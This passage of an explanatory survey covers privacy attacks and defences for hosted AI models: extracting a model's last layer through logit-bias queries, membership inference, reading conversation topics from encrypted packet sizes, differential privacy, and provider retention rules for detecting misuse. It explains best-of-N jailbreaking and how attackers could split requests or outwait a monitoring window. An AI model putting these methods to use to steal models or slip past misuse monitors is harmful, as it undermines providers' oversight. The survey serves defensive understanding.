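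In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted one layer of a model. Unlike the dishonest clients in Muse, they used only queries that the service allowed. Their attack targets the last layer, which multiplies the hidden state by a weight matrix *W* to compute the score of each token in the vocabulary before softmax.

Take a model with three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, where *W* has the rows (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts might give:

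| Hidden state (secret) | Scores |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 4, 1) |
| (2, 1) | (4, 7, 3) |
| (1, 3) | (7, 6, −1) |

In every row, the second score is the sum of the other two. The third list is five times the first minus twice the second. Such patterns are unavoidable because all three scores come from two hidden numbers. The rank is the smallest number of lists from which an attacker can build all the others. Here it is 2, the length of the hidden state. In general, if *Q* is the table of all the scores and *H* the table of all the hidden states, with one column per prompt, then *Q* = *WH*. The rank of *Q* can't exceed the length of the hidden state, and normally equals it when there are enough varied prompts.

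The scores reveal most of *W* too. The first two lists, written as columns, are *W* multiplied by an unknown two-by-two table. The attacker can't work out that table from the scores, because a model with different weights and hidden states could produce exactly the same ones.

Commercial services gave the logarithms of the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but they also let customers add a bias to any token's score. If the top token scores 9 and another scores 2, a bias of 10 raises the second to 12 and puts it in the top five. The two logarithms now differ by 3, so the attacker subtracts the bias and learns that the second token's real score is 7 below the first's. Each query reveals four scores this way, because the top token takes one of the five places.

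| OpenAI model | Hidden state | Cost of finding its length | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 numbers | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 numbers | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 numbers | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved the tests in advance and confirmed all five lengths. However, the attack recovers only a small part of a model. In LLaMA-7B, the last layer holds about 131 million weights, or 2% of the model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers before it.

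OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper suggests refusing requests that both use a bias and ask for log probabilities, since the attack costs about ten times as much without that combination. The attack would still be possible, because an attacker who sees only the chosen token can raise another token's bias until that token is chosen instead, which reveals the gap between their scores. The paper also suggests watching for suspicious queries, but a server that computes under homomorphic encryption (HE) can't read the queries.

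The clinic couldn't use the rank attack on the company's classifier, because the classifier produces only two scores, for "suspicious" and "clear", far fewer than the numbers in its hidden state. The clinic could still train a copy of the classifier on the labels it receives, as attackers did with partly protected networks.

### Whose records were in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model trained on people with cancer, where finding that someone's record was in the training data reveals that they have the illness.

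Membership inference relies on the fact that a network usually fits its training examples a little better than other data. A small error alone isn't enough evidence that a record was used in training, because some records are easy for any model. In stronger attacks, the attacker therefore trains reference models, some with the record and some without it. Suppose the error on a record averages 1.8 in the first group and 2.1 in the second. If the target model's error is 1.85, the record was probably in its training data.

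Researchers often measure the success of membership inference by the AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion weights. When models saw each text once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Repetition raised the AUC for a small model from 0.620 after one pass over its data to 0.744 after two passes over half of it.

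Earlier studies reported an AUC of around 0.8, but many compared old texts with texts written after the model's training ended, so an attack could do well by recognising recent writing. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched the two groups by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The best of 18 attacks then had an average AUC of 0.68. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42.

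Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled experiment, in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. For comparison, the attack could use the developer's original model, which had seen the same data apart from the substitutions. Even with this advantage, which no real attacker has, the AUC for documents seen once was 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, the attack identified 3.8% of members.

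If 100 of 10,000 suspected documents were in the training data, the attack would, at those rates, correctly identify about four and wrongly flag 99. A refined version with a separate threshold for each kind of text identified 31.4% of training documents, but it would still wrongly flag about three documents for every one it correctly identified.

Combining evidence from several documents makes detection easier, though. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. Repeated documents were also easier to detect, and the attack identified most papers once the model had trained on them somewhere between four and eight times. A publisher checking whether a large language model trained on its archive is therefore much more likely to find out than a patient checking for a single record.

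The clinic's patients are less safe than these figures suggest, because training an image classifier typically involves many passes over a few thousand scans. However, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that standard precautions against overfitting, or starting from an already trained network, greatly weaken the attack used by Hayes and colleagues without making the model less useful.

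### Reading a topic from packet sizes

TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides a message's contents but not its approximate length, because it adds a roughly constant number of bytes. If the cloud replies "suspicious" or "clear", the "suspicious" reply is five bytes longer, so anyone on the clinic's Wi-Fi could learn the result from its size. The company can prevent this by padding both replies to the same length.

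Language models are harder to protect because they usually send an answer piece by piece as they generate it. If each word of "No tumour found" travels in its own packet with 100 extra bytes, an eavesdropper sees packets of 102, 106 and 105 bytes. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used a language model to reconstruct plausible text from such sequences of lengths.

Some services group tokens together, which hides the length of each one. McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed in *Whisper Leak* that packet sizes and timing can still reveal a conversation's topic. They sent each of 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the encrypted traffic, holding back a fifth of the versions for testing.

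McDonald and Bar Or measured average precision, where precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic. Random guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored at least 97% for 17 of the 28 models. (The paper says 17 exceeded 98%, but its table shows only 12 above that level.) Google's Gemini models scored between 82% and 84%, and Amazon's Nova models between 71% and 78%.

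They also projected what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. In this projection, an eavesdropper could catch a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms for 17 models. The projection goes well beyond the data. For several models, precision drops straight from 100% to 10.5% when the eavesdropper tries to catch half of the target conversations, which is what a single false alarm among about 2,300 test questions would produce. "No false alarms" therefore probably means none in about 2,300 questions, which is too few to show that the false-alarm rate is well below one in 10,000.

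OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or didn't answer. According to Microsoft's blog post about the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), OpenAI and later Microsoft added an "obfuscation" field to each piece of an answer and filled it with random text of varying length. Mistral added a similar field called "p".

| Countermeasure | Score before | Score after |
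|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The first row comes from Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini and the other two from OpenAI's. Fake packets also double or triple the traffic. Microsoft no longer considers the remaining risk practical. That may be right for rare topics, where even a few false alarms would outnumber the real targets. But *NetEcho* (2025) found the existing defences ineffective across seven common ways of deploying language models. It reconstructed both prompts and answers with an average success rate of 95%.

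Traffic can also identify the model. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models. Their classifier correctly identified the model 97.7% of the time and which of six kinds of prompt was used 76.7% of the time. For groups of AI agents working together, it identified which of ten tasks they were doing with up to 90.7% accuracy. These conditions favoured the eavesdropper, who had labelled examples of every model, kind of prompt and task, and knew where each exchange began and ended.

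A trusted execution environment (TEE) doesn't prevent these leaks, since its encrypted answers cross the same network. Homomorphic encryption (HE) hides the length of individual words better, because a ciphertext's size depends on the scheme's settings and not on the value inside. For a short classification, fixed-length replies are enough. For longer answers, a customer can turn off streaming, so that only the total length and the response time are visible.

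### Limiting what an output says about one person

Padding hides the size of an answer from outsiders. To limit what the answer itself reveals about the training data, the model owner can use differential privacy. A randomised procedure *A* is *ε*-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and for every possible output *t*,

P[*A*(*D*) = *t*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · P[*A*(*D*′) = *t*].

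With *ε* = 0.1, the factor *e*^*ε* is about 1.105. If an output has a probability of 10% without a patient's scan, adding the scan can raise it to at most 11.05%. A smaller *ε* gives more privacy. Most training methods use a looser version that adds a tiny number *δ* to the right-hand side.

The definition of differential privacy directly limits membership inference. An attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly identify at most *e*^*ε* × 1% of members, plus *δ*. For *ε* = 2, that is about 7.4%. The attack on OLMo identified only 3.8% of members without any such protection, but that was an average over many documents. Differential privacy gives the same limit for every record, including an unusual scan that a network would otherwise memorize.

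Each additional release from the same data weakens the privacy guarantee. If the company publishes one result with *ε* = 1 and another with *ε* = 2, the combined guarantee is *ε* = 3.

### Clipping and noise

The usual way to train a network privately is to change gradient descent in two places. The program computes a separate gradient for each example and shortens any that exceed a set length. It then adds random noise to their sum before updating the weights.

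Suppose the limit on a gradient's length is 1 and two scans give the gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, −0.4). The first has a length of 5, so the program clips it by dividing it by 5, which gives (0.6, 0.8). The second has a length of 0.5 and stays as it is. The sum is (0.9, 0.4), and adding noise of, say, (−0.5, 0.7) gives (0.4, 1.1). Clipping ensures that no scan can change the sum by more than 1, and noise of a similar size hides whether any one scan was included.

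In a batch of two scans, the noise almost hides the useful signal. The sum grows as scans are added, but the noise stays the same size, so private training needs very large batches. This makes it a poor fit for a clinic with a few thousand scans.

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes the largest open language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The model has a billion weights, and each of its 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences of text. Its guarantee is *ε* ≤ 2 with a *δ* of about one in nine billion. Google's researchers gave it the beginnings of about a million training passages and detected no case where it reproduced the continuation, while all the ordinary Gemma models reproduced some.

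| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

VaultGemma performs roughly like GPT-2, a non-private model from 2019. Some of its gap to Gemma 3 comes from its older design and training recipe rather than privacy. VaultGemma also seems less factually accurate than Gemma 3 in longer answers. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), its factual accuracy on questions about AI averaged 43.2%, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3.

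The guarantee also applies to only one sequence of 1,024 tokens, and the training data could include the same document up to seven times. If seven copies are in separate sequences, the guarantee weakens to *ε* = 14, which allows output probabilities to differ by a factor of more than a million.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that this kind of training protects against an attacker who holds the weights, while most customers see only answers. A company that keeps its weights secret therefore loses accuracy to guard against a kind of access its customers don't have. This objection is fair as long as the weights stay secret, but an owner who publishes them or fears their theft needs the stronger protection.

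### Why noise cannot hide the prompt

Private training does not protect the clinic's new scan, because the server still receives it in readable form. The clinic could add noise to the scan before sending it, an approach called local differential privacy. Google has used this approach to collect statistics about web browsers, and it works for statistics because the noise averages out over many users.

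The noise in a single scan cannot be averaged out. Suppose the clinic adds enough noise to achieve *ε* = 1 between any two possible scans. Any answer the server computes from the noisy scan obeys the same limit. If the network flags 10% of healthy scans as suspicious, it can flag at most 27% of scans with tumours, however good it is. The noise hides the difference between healthy scans and scans with tumours that the clinic is paying the server to detect.

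Encryption avoids this conflict because it hides the scan from the server without destroying any information, so the clinic still gets the full answer. But encryption doesn't limit what that answer reveals about the patients in the company's training data. Differential privacy limits this, though it doesn't hide the weights or the prompt, so the rank attack could still recover the last layer of a privately trained model.

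Hospitals that train a network together on two servers, as in SecureML, may need both secret sharing and noise. Secret sharing hides their records from the servers, and noise limits what the trained network reveals about a patient. Each server can add its own noise to its share of the gradient, so neither knows the total noise or can subtract it. Clipping, which limits each patient's effect on the gradient, is harder to add because the servers would have to compute a separate gradient for every patient and run a slow comparison of its length against a limit without revealing the length.

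## Detecting misuse without keeping customers' prompts

Providers have their own security requirement, which is to detect when someone uses a capable model for serious harm. Any defence that hides prompts from the provider makes this harder. In 2026 this conflict became a public dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI over whether business customers must let a provider keep their prompts.

### Attacks that no single request reveals

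A filter that reads each prompt separately can catch an open request for help with a cyberattack, but it may miss someone who splits the request across conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question on its own could come from the company's own security staff.

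Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. If the model refuses each variation independently with 99% probability, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The successful prompt may look no worse than the others, but 300 nearly identical prompts from one account are easy to recognise.

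Stolen access keys are a third case. A thief might use the clinic's key to ask about breaking into networks. Each question might be normal from a security firm, but it would be very odd from an account that has only summarised patient records. The clinic would want to know about this as much as the provider would.

Better models make such attacks more dangerous. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

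To find patterns across requests, a provider has to keep some information about earlier ones, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). It could keep just a label for each request, such as "asked about software flaws", and delete the text. But labels record only what the filter was looking for at the time, so a provider that later learned of a new kind of attack couldn't search old requests for it.

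### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and answers for its most capable models, which it calls covered models. The first covered models were Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5. The rule affected only organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), because Anthropic already stored other customers' data.

Anthropic said its employees could not read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could read conversations that automated systems had flagged, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* adds that Anthropic's general policy let it keep flagged content for up to two years.

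These controls apply to Anthropic's own staff. They offer less protection against an intruder like those in the Dragos test, who could also take the stored prompts.

On Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon keeps customers' prompts for up to 30 days and its own staff may review them, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a copy of Amazon's announcement. Amazon doesn't have to share the prompts with Anthropic.

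Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, as did the ARC Prize Foundation, which would have had to expose its private test questions to run its verified tests. Anthropic had expected objections, writing in an August risk report quoted by Axios that the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but was "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". That supports keeping data for some time, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic never argued for 30 days in particular.

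### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) agreed that some serious risks are visible only across several interactions, but objected that letting a provider keep sensitive content conflicts with many organisations' security obligations. OpenAI said it would continue to offer zero data retention (ZDR) to eligible business customers, and previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) as a way to monitor them.

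PSP keeps the customer's prompts and the model's answers in encrypted storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's software examines related requests together and raises an alert if it finds a suspicious pattern. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

By late November, OpenAI's documentation listed this arrangement as "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" and referred customers to a technical white paper. It also described two arrangements under which OpenAI stores the data. Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps flagged content and a sample of requests in encrypted logs for automated review. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI's staff may read content that its classifiers flag.

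Customers don't always choose between these. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a customer for particular models, after written notice. It can impose Safety Retention if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". ZDR is therefore less dependable than OpenAI's August statement suggests, since a hospital that builds a service around ZDR could lose it when switching to a new model.

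### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's position on 1 September with *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a customer can keep the monitoring data in its own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of this data for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

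Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Many of them already monitored their own staff and accepted the need to monitor AI agents too. They objected to outside reviewers because strict rules govern who may see legal advice, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety.

The length of the rolling window matters because an attacker could wait between steps until the earlier ones have dropped out of it. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify the length, though *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that customers will have to store the data for the same 30 days as before.

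| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers stay | Review by the provider's staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ZDR | Not stored | None |
| OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | Storage the customer controls | None |
| OpenAI, Private Retention with PSP | Encrypted logs at OpenAI | Only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI | Possible for flagged content |
| Anthropic, 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud company | Possible for flagged content |
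| Anthropic, EFS | The customer's cloud account, if it chooses | None required |

OpenAI's rows leave out images that may show child sexual abuse, which have separate rules.

In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* described the EFS rollout as still to come. Until EFS arrives, eligible customers can use ZDR with Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for their own internal business applications. Anthropic's real-time filters still check this traffic, but the company has for now accepted a gap it had called essential to close. It can reasonably argue that an approved bank is less likely to be an attacker than an unknown customer. But thieves can steal a bank's access keys, and the rule was partly meant to catch such thieves.

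### Who reads the data, and who can check

OpenAI and Anthropic both emphasise that their employees don't need to read the content, but *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that their software still does, wherever the customer stores it. A customer who controls the storage and keys can block access to old prompts and can use its access log to see when the provider's program read them, but not what the program then did with the text.

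It isn't clear where Anthropic's program will run. Sholto Douglas, a member of its technical staff, described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you", which suggests that customers might run it themselves. But Wells Fargo's security chief, quoted in Anthropic's announcement, says that Anthropic operates the detection. The announcement also lists data egress fees among the costs, which cloud companies usually charge when data leaves their network or one of its regions. If the text leaves the customer's account for analysis, the customer again depends on the provider's promise to delete it.

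Attestation could give better evidence by showing which program reads the data. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, proposes combining protected hardware with safety checks so that employees don't need routine access to the data. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a related system for studying how people use AI features. In that system, client devices can verify the code that will process their data, subject to the known weaknesses of trusted execution environments (TEEs).

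Google also applies differential privacy to its statistics. This would not work for misuse alerts, because they have to identify individual users, and differential privacy hides the effect of any one user.

Even with attestation, customers would need to know what the program looks for. The provider writes the rules, and by August neither company had disclosed its specific criteria or published an independent audit. Keeping some rules secret is reasonable because attackers could use them to avoid detection, but customers can't tell whether the secret rules cover only serious misuse.

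Sending only a category and a severity reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If OpenAI had 16 categories and four levels of severity, there would be only 64 possible alerts, far too few to carry a patient's record. But if somebody added a category for a particular merger, that one category would be enough to reveal whether a law firm was working on it. Who can change the definitions of the alerts therefore matters more than how many alerts are possible.

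### After a false alarm

Most alerts are likely to be wrong, because few customers are attackers. Suppose a provider has a million business accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers. A system that flags 90% of the attackers and 0.1% of the honest customers would flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 honest customers, and somebody would have to look at the prompts to tell the two groups apart.

Under EFS the customer's own staff review the alerts. They can clear a false alarm without showing anyone else the data, but the customer needs people who can handle the alerts, which a bank has and a small clinic probably doesn't. The arrangement works against thieves, rogue employees and misbehaving agents. If the customer is the attacker, it receives the alerts about its own misuse, and Anthropic has to rely on its other safeguards.

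OpenAI receives its own signal under PSP, so it can act against a malicious customer, but its only evidence is a label. A hospital whose virus research set off an alarm could appeal and choose to share the relevant prompts with OpenAI. If OpenAI had already suspended its account, the hospital would be under pressure to share them. Tetali lists appeals among the open problems with such designs.

Gogia told CBINEWS that Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. That was a fair description in August. Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI in one respect, because under EFS the customer holds the alert as well.

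### Laws that override the promise

American law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans uploaded images for it and, even under zero data retention (ZDR), keeps any image its classifier flags so that a person can review it. If a clinic sends photographs of children for a medical opinion and the classifier flags one by mistake, an OpenAI employee could review it.

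Courts can also stop a provider from deleting data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* describes a 2025 order in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI that required the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have erased, including some that users had already deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect ZDR customers because it had never kept their data. PSP and EFS reintroduce a stored copy, but on the customer's side. As of August, neither company had addressed whether a court could demand that copy in a suit against the AI company. A court might also demand it in a suit against the customer, which previously would have had no such log unless it kept its own.

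A customer that has signed OpenAI's healthcare agreement can send patients' health information to eligible services under Private Retention or Safety Retention. The clinic might therefore be legally able to use a service that keeps its patients' records, and would have to decide whether to do so.

### When the provider can read nothing

Encrypted inference would hide more from the provider than ZDR does. With homomorphic encryption (HE), the provider could not read the prompt or the answer, so its real-time filters would stop working too. Storing the ciphertexts would not help, because only the customer could decrypt them.

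A model trained to refuse harmful requests would still refuse most of them, since that behaviour comes from its weights. But the provider would see only how many requests arrived, when, and how large they were, so nobody would notice an attacker sending hundreds of variations of the same prompt. At Bel-0's speed, 300 attempts with 100-token answers would take a little over five hours.

Bel-0 adds little danger because the small model it runs has public weights, so anyone can already run that model unobserved. The problem would become serious if a company offered its most capable model this way.

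The provider could run a misuse filter on the encrypted prompt, but the verdict would also be encrypted with the customer's key. The provider would have to ask the customer to decrypt the verdict and prove that they had reported it honestly. Looking for patterns across several customers would be even harder, because each has a different key.

A TEE avoids much of this difficulty because the program inside it works on readable text, so it can check for misuse while keeping the text from the provider's staff. The checks become part of the software that customers have to trust. Providers also have to update the checks as attackers find new methods, and every update changes the fingerprint that customers' software must approve.

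## How taxonomies classify the defences

Published reviews disagree about how to classify these defences. One lists Slalom, which pairs an enclave with an untrusted graphics processor (GPU), among the enclave methods. Another mentions Slalom only as an example of work it leaves out, and a third excludes all defences that need special hardware. The reviewers start from different questions, so their categories are useful only to readers who know what those questions are.

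### Where each review starts

*A review of privacy-preserving techniques for deep learning* (Boulemtafes, Derhab and Challal, 2020) classifies defences first by privacy task and last by technology. The tasks are training, prediction and sharing a trained model, since data can leak during each. The clinic would look under prediction, where homomorphic encryption (HE) is one option.

Ng and Chow's 2023 review, *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), classifies inference tasks by who must not see the model's weights. In oblivious inference, a company runs its own model and hides the weights from the client. In outsourced inference, it puts the model on other people's servers and hides the weights from those servers too. The review classifies training tasks by the number of data owners, with one in outsourced training and several in private training.

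Of the more than 50 systems they reviewed, all those that split data between non-colluding servers handle outsourced inference, but none of those that mix HE with secret sharing or garbled circuits, such as Delphi, do. The company in the running example rents its machines, so Delphi would leave the weights readable to the cloud operator, even though it would hide the scan from the company.

*Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning on Machine Learning as a Service* (Tanuwidjaja, Choi and colleagues, 2020) classifies attackers separately, by whether they follow the protocol, whether their computing power is limited, and when they choose which parties to control. A static attacker controls the same parties throughout, while an adaptive one picks them as the protocol runs. A mobile attacker can also lose control of a party and move on to another.

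The last distinction matters for secret sharing. Suppose an intruder copies the pieces on one of SecureML's servers, loses access, and later breaks into the other server. The intruder never controls both servers at once but can still combine the pieces, unless the servers re-randomised them between the two break-ins.

Cabrero-Holgueras and Pastrana (2021), in another review titled *SoK*, sort systems mainly by cryptographic technique and by whether one server or several parties do the computing. They also looked for each system's code and found it for only three of the ten training systems they reviewed. The public code for one of the three, ABY3, left out the protection against malicious parties described in its paper.

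Mann and colleagues first treat each inference protocol as a black box and classify it by how many parties it needs, what attacker it withstands, what it keeps secret, which networks it can run, and whether the client must stay online. Some of these properties are connected. For example, a protocol that exchanges messages after every layer reveals the number and types of layers, while one that sends a single encrypted request, like CryptoNets, can hide them.

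Duy and colleagues start with the hardware. Their survey of more than 140 works covers attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs), the conflicting needs of the parties who share a TEE, and the engineering required to fit a neural network inside one. They list the training program as an asset alongside the data and the model, because someone hired to train a model may want to keep their methods secret from the cloud operator.

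### Reviews of private language models

Newer reviews focus on transformers. *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (2024) explains why methods for image classifiers don't carry over easily. Transformers use difficult nonlinear functions and multiply large matrices by each other, whereas earlier work mostly multiplied a matrix by a vector.

*Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025) sorts methods by the kind of layer they speed up. It cites a system based on multi-party computation (MPC) that spent over 85% of its time on nonlinear layers, and one based on homomorphic encryption (HE) that spent around 60%. These shares change as designers improve one kind of layer or the other. In EncFormer, by contrast, linear operations took most of the time.

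Das and colleagues ask whether two published results can be compared. They give every system a card that records the assumed attacker, the model, the network and what the running time includes, then compare the cards in pairs. Three quarters of the pairs differ in the attacker or the number of parties, and just over half differ in how closely the protected model follows the original.

Their example is BOLT and BumbleBee, two systems that researchers often compare. Both run the same model between two parties, and they match on six of the eight tests. The other two can't be checked because BOLT's paper doesn't state whether its reported resource use is an average over a batch, and BumbleBee's paper gives the number of message rounds only for parts of the protocol.

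Das and colleagues also checked how reproducible their classification was by having a language model fill in the cards again from the papers, without seeing the first version. The two versions agreed on 87% to 98% of entries for properties such as the technique and the attacker, but on only 70% of all factual entries. They reviewed the disagreements and corrected 4% of the entries, so most of the disagreements had other causes, such as badly converted text and details that the model did not infer.

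### Slalom and Delphi in three schemes

| Review | Slalom | Delphi |
|---|---|---|
| Tanuwidjaja and colleagues | Secure enclaves | Hybrid, judging by its predecessor Gazelle |
| Cabrero-Holgueras and Pastrana | Trusted hardware, outside the review's scope | Hybrid inference |
| Mann and colleagues | Excluded | One client and one server, semi-honest, interactive |

The two reviews that classify Delphi as a hybrid define the term differently. For Tanuwidjaja and colleagues, a hybrid combines two of the review's main techniques, such as HE and MPC. Cabrero-Holgueras and Pastrana also include systems that switch between different kinds of MPC. As a result, Chameleon, ABY3 and SecureNN are MPC systems in the first review and hybrids in the second.

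Neither review applies its definition of a hybrid strictly. SecureML switches between secret sharing and garbled circuits and can use HE to generate its triples, so it should be a hybrid under both definitions, but both reviews classify it as MPC.

Slalom's label leaves out more about how it works. Slalom exists to hand work from an enclave to a GPU, yet Tanuwidjaja and colleagues list the enclave's lack of GPU access as its weakness. It confirms the GPU's results with Freivalds' check, not with zero-knowledge proofs as Cabrero-Holgueras and Pastrana write. Freivalds' check takes far less computation and hides nothing from the enclave that runs it.

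Later papers describe the design more accurately. *SpliTEE* (2026) calls Slalom both private and verifiable, and Saini and colleagues put systems that divide work between a TEE and an ordinary GPU in their own class. Membership in that class still indicates little about security, because it includes both Slalom, whose masks work like a one-time pad, and the systems with reused masks that Saini and colleagues broke.

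*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) divides the field into cryptographic, obfuscation-based and TEE-assisted methods. Slalom fits at least two categories, since its masks are cryptographic and its enclave is a TEE. SpliTEE is even harder to place because it runs part of a language model in a TEE and adds differentially private noise to what it sends to the GPU.

### What the categories leave out

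A hybrid defence relies on the assumptions of all its parts, and a single label doesn't show them all. Delphi hides the scan with secret sharing but also depends on the security of its homomorphic encryption. If the company stored the clinic's encrypted mask and the masked scan, and somebody broke the encryption years later, the company could remove the mask. A three-server system that never encrypts its masks this way doesn't have this weakness, but it is insecure if any two of its servers collude.

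Most of these reviews classify defences by secrecy and treat integrity as a side issue. Tanuwidjaja and colleagues score each system on the privacy of the client's data, the model and the result, so the version of Slalom that checks the GPU's work without masking the data would get no credit for that check. Duy and colleagues leave integrity attacks out of their survey. Sharma and Chen note that the confidential training methods they review assume the data and the model stay intact.

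This is why the reviews have no natural place for proofs of inference or for hired trainers who plant backdoors. Cabrero-Holgueras and Pastrana discuss zero-knowledge proofs, but as a component of MPC that makes the parties follow the protocol. Mann and colleagues record whether a protocol withstands malicious parties, which is closer, but the clinic still can't tell from that whether the company used the weights it advertised.

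The older reviews are also dated. The newest HE-only inference system in Cabrero-Holgueras and Pastrana's 2021 review was from 2018, so they concluded that researchers were losing interest in HE-only systems. Bel-0 and Themis have since used only HE to run language models with 8 billion weights. Duy and colleagues concentrate on Intel's SGX and on TrustZone, a TEE for phones and other small devices, while current services protect whole virtual machines and GPUs.

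Duy and colleagues' list of parties also omits the reseller that forwards a request. It includes the data owner, the model owner and the platform owner, which covers the clinic, the company and the cloud operator. Resellers were at the centre of several leaks in the Dragos test, so the 2026 review by Zhou and colleagues, which treats intermediaries as a separate party, is better suited to that market.

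### The defences side by side

The table below starts with what the clinic or the company wants to protect. The sizes and overheads come from different systems and machines, so they allow only rough comparisons.

| Defence | Protects | From whom | Main assumption | Integrity | Training | Largest model shown | Cost compared with plain computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | Past prompts and answers | Later intruders and staff | The provider deletes them | No | Not covered | Any | Almost none |
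| HE | Input and answer | The server | The lattice problem stays hard | No | Small networks | 8 billion weights | Bel-0: 70 times slower, at least 600 times the price |
| Secret sharing between servers | Input, answer and weights | Each server | The servers don't collude | Rarely | Small networks | 13 billion | Hundreds to tens of thousands of times |
| Protocol between client and owner | Input and answer; weights | The owner; the client | Usually that both follow the protocol | Rarely | No | 7 billion | Up to tens of thousands of times |
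| TEE with masked GPU work | Input and answer | The GPU's operator | The TEE is secure and masks are never reused | Yes | No | VGG16 (Slalom) | At least 5 times, plus preparation |
| Scrambling | Input or weights | The server or device owner | Nobody can undo it; attackers often have | No | No | 6 billion (PermLLM) | Usually less than full MPC |
| Whole model in a TEE | Input and answer, sometimes weights | The operator's software and staff | No physical tampering, no flaw in the software | Yes | Probably | 175 billion | Up to about 1.2 times |
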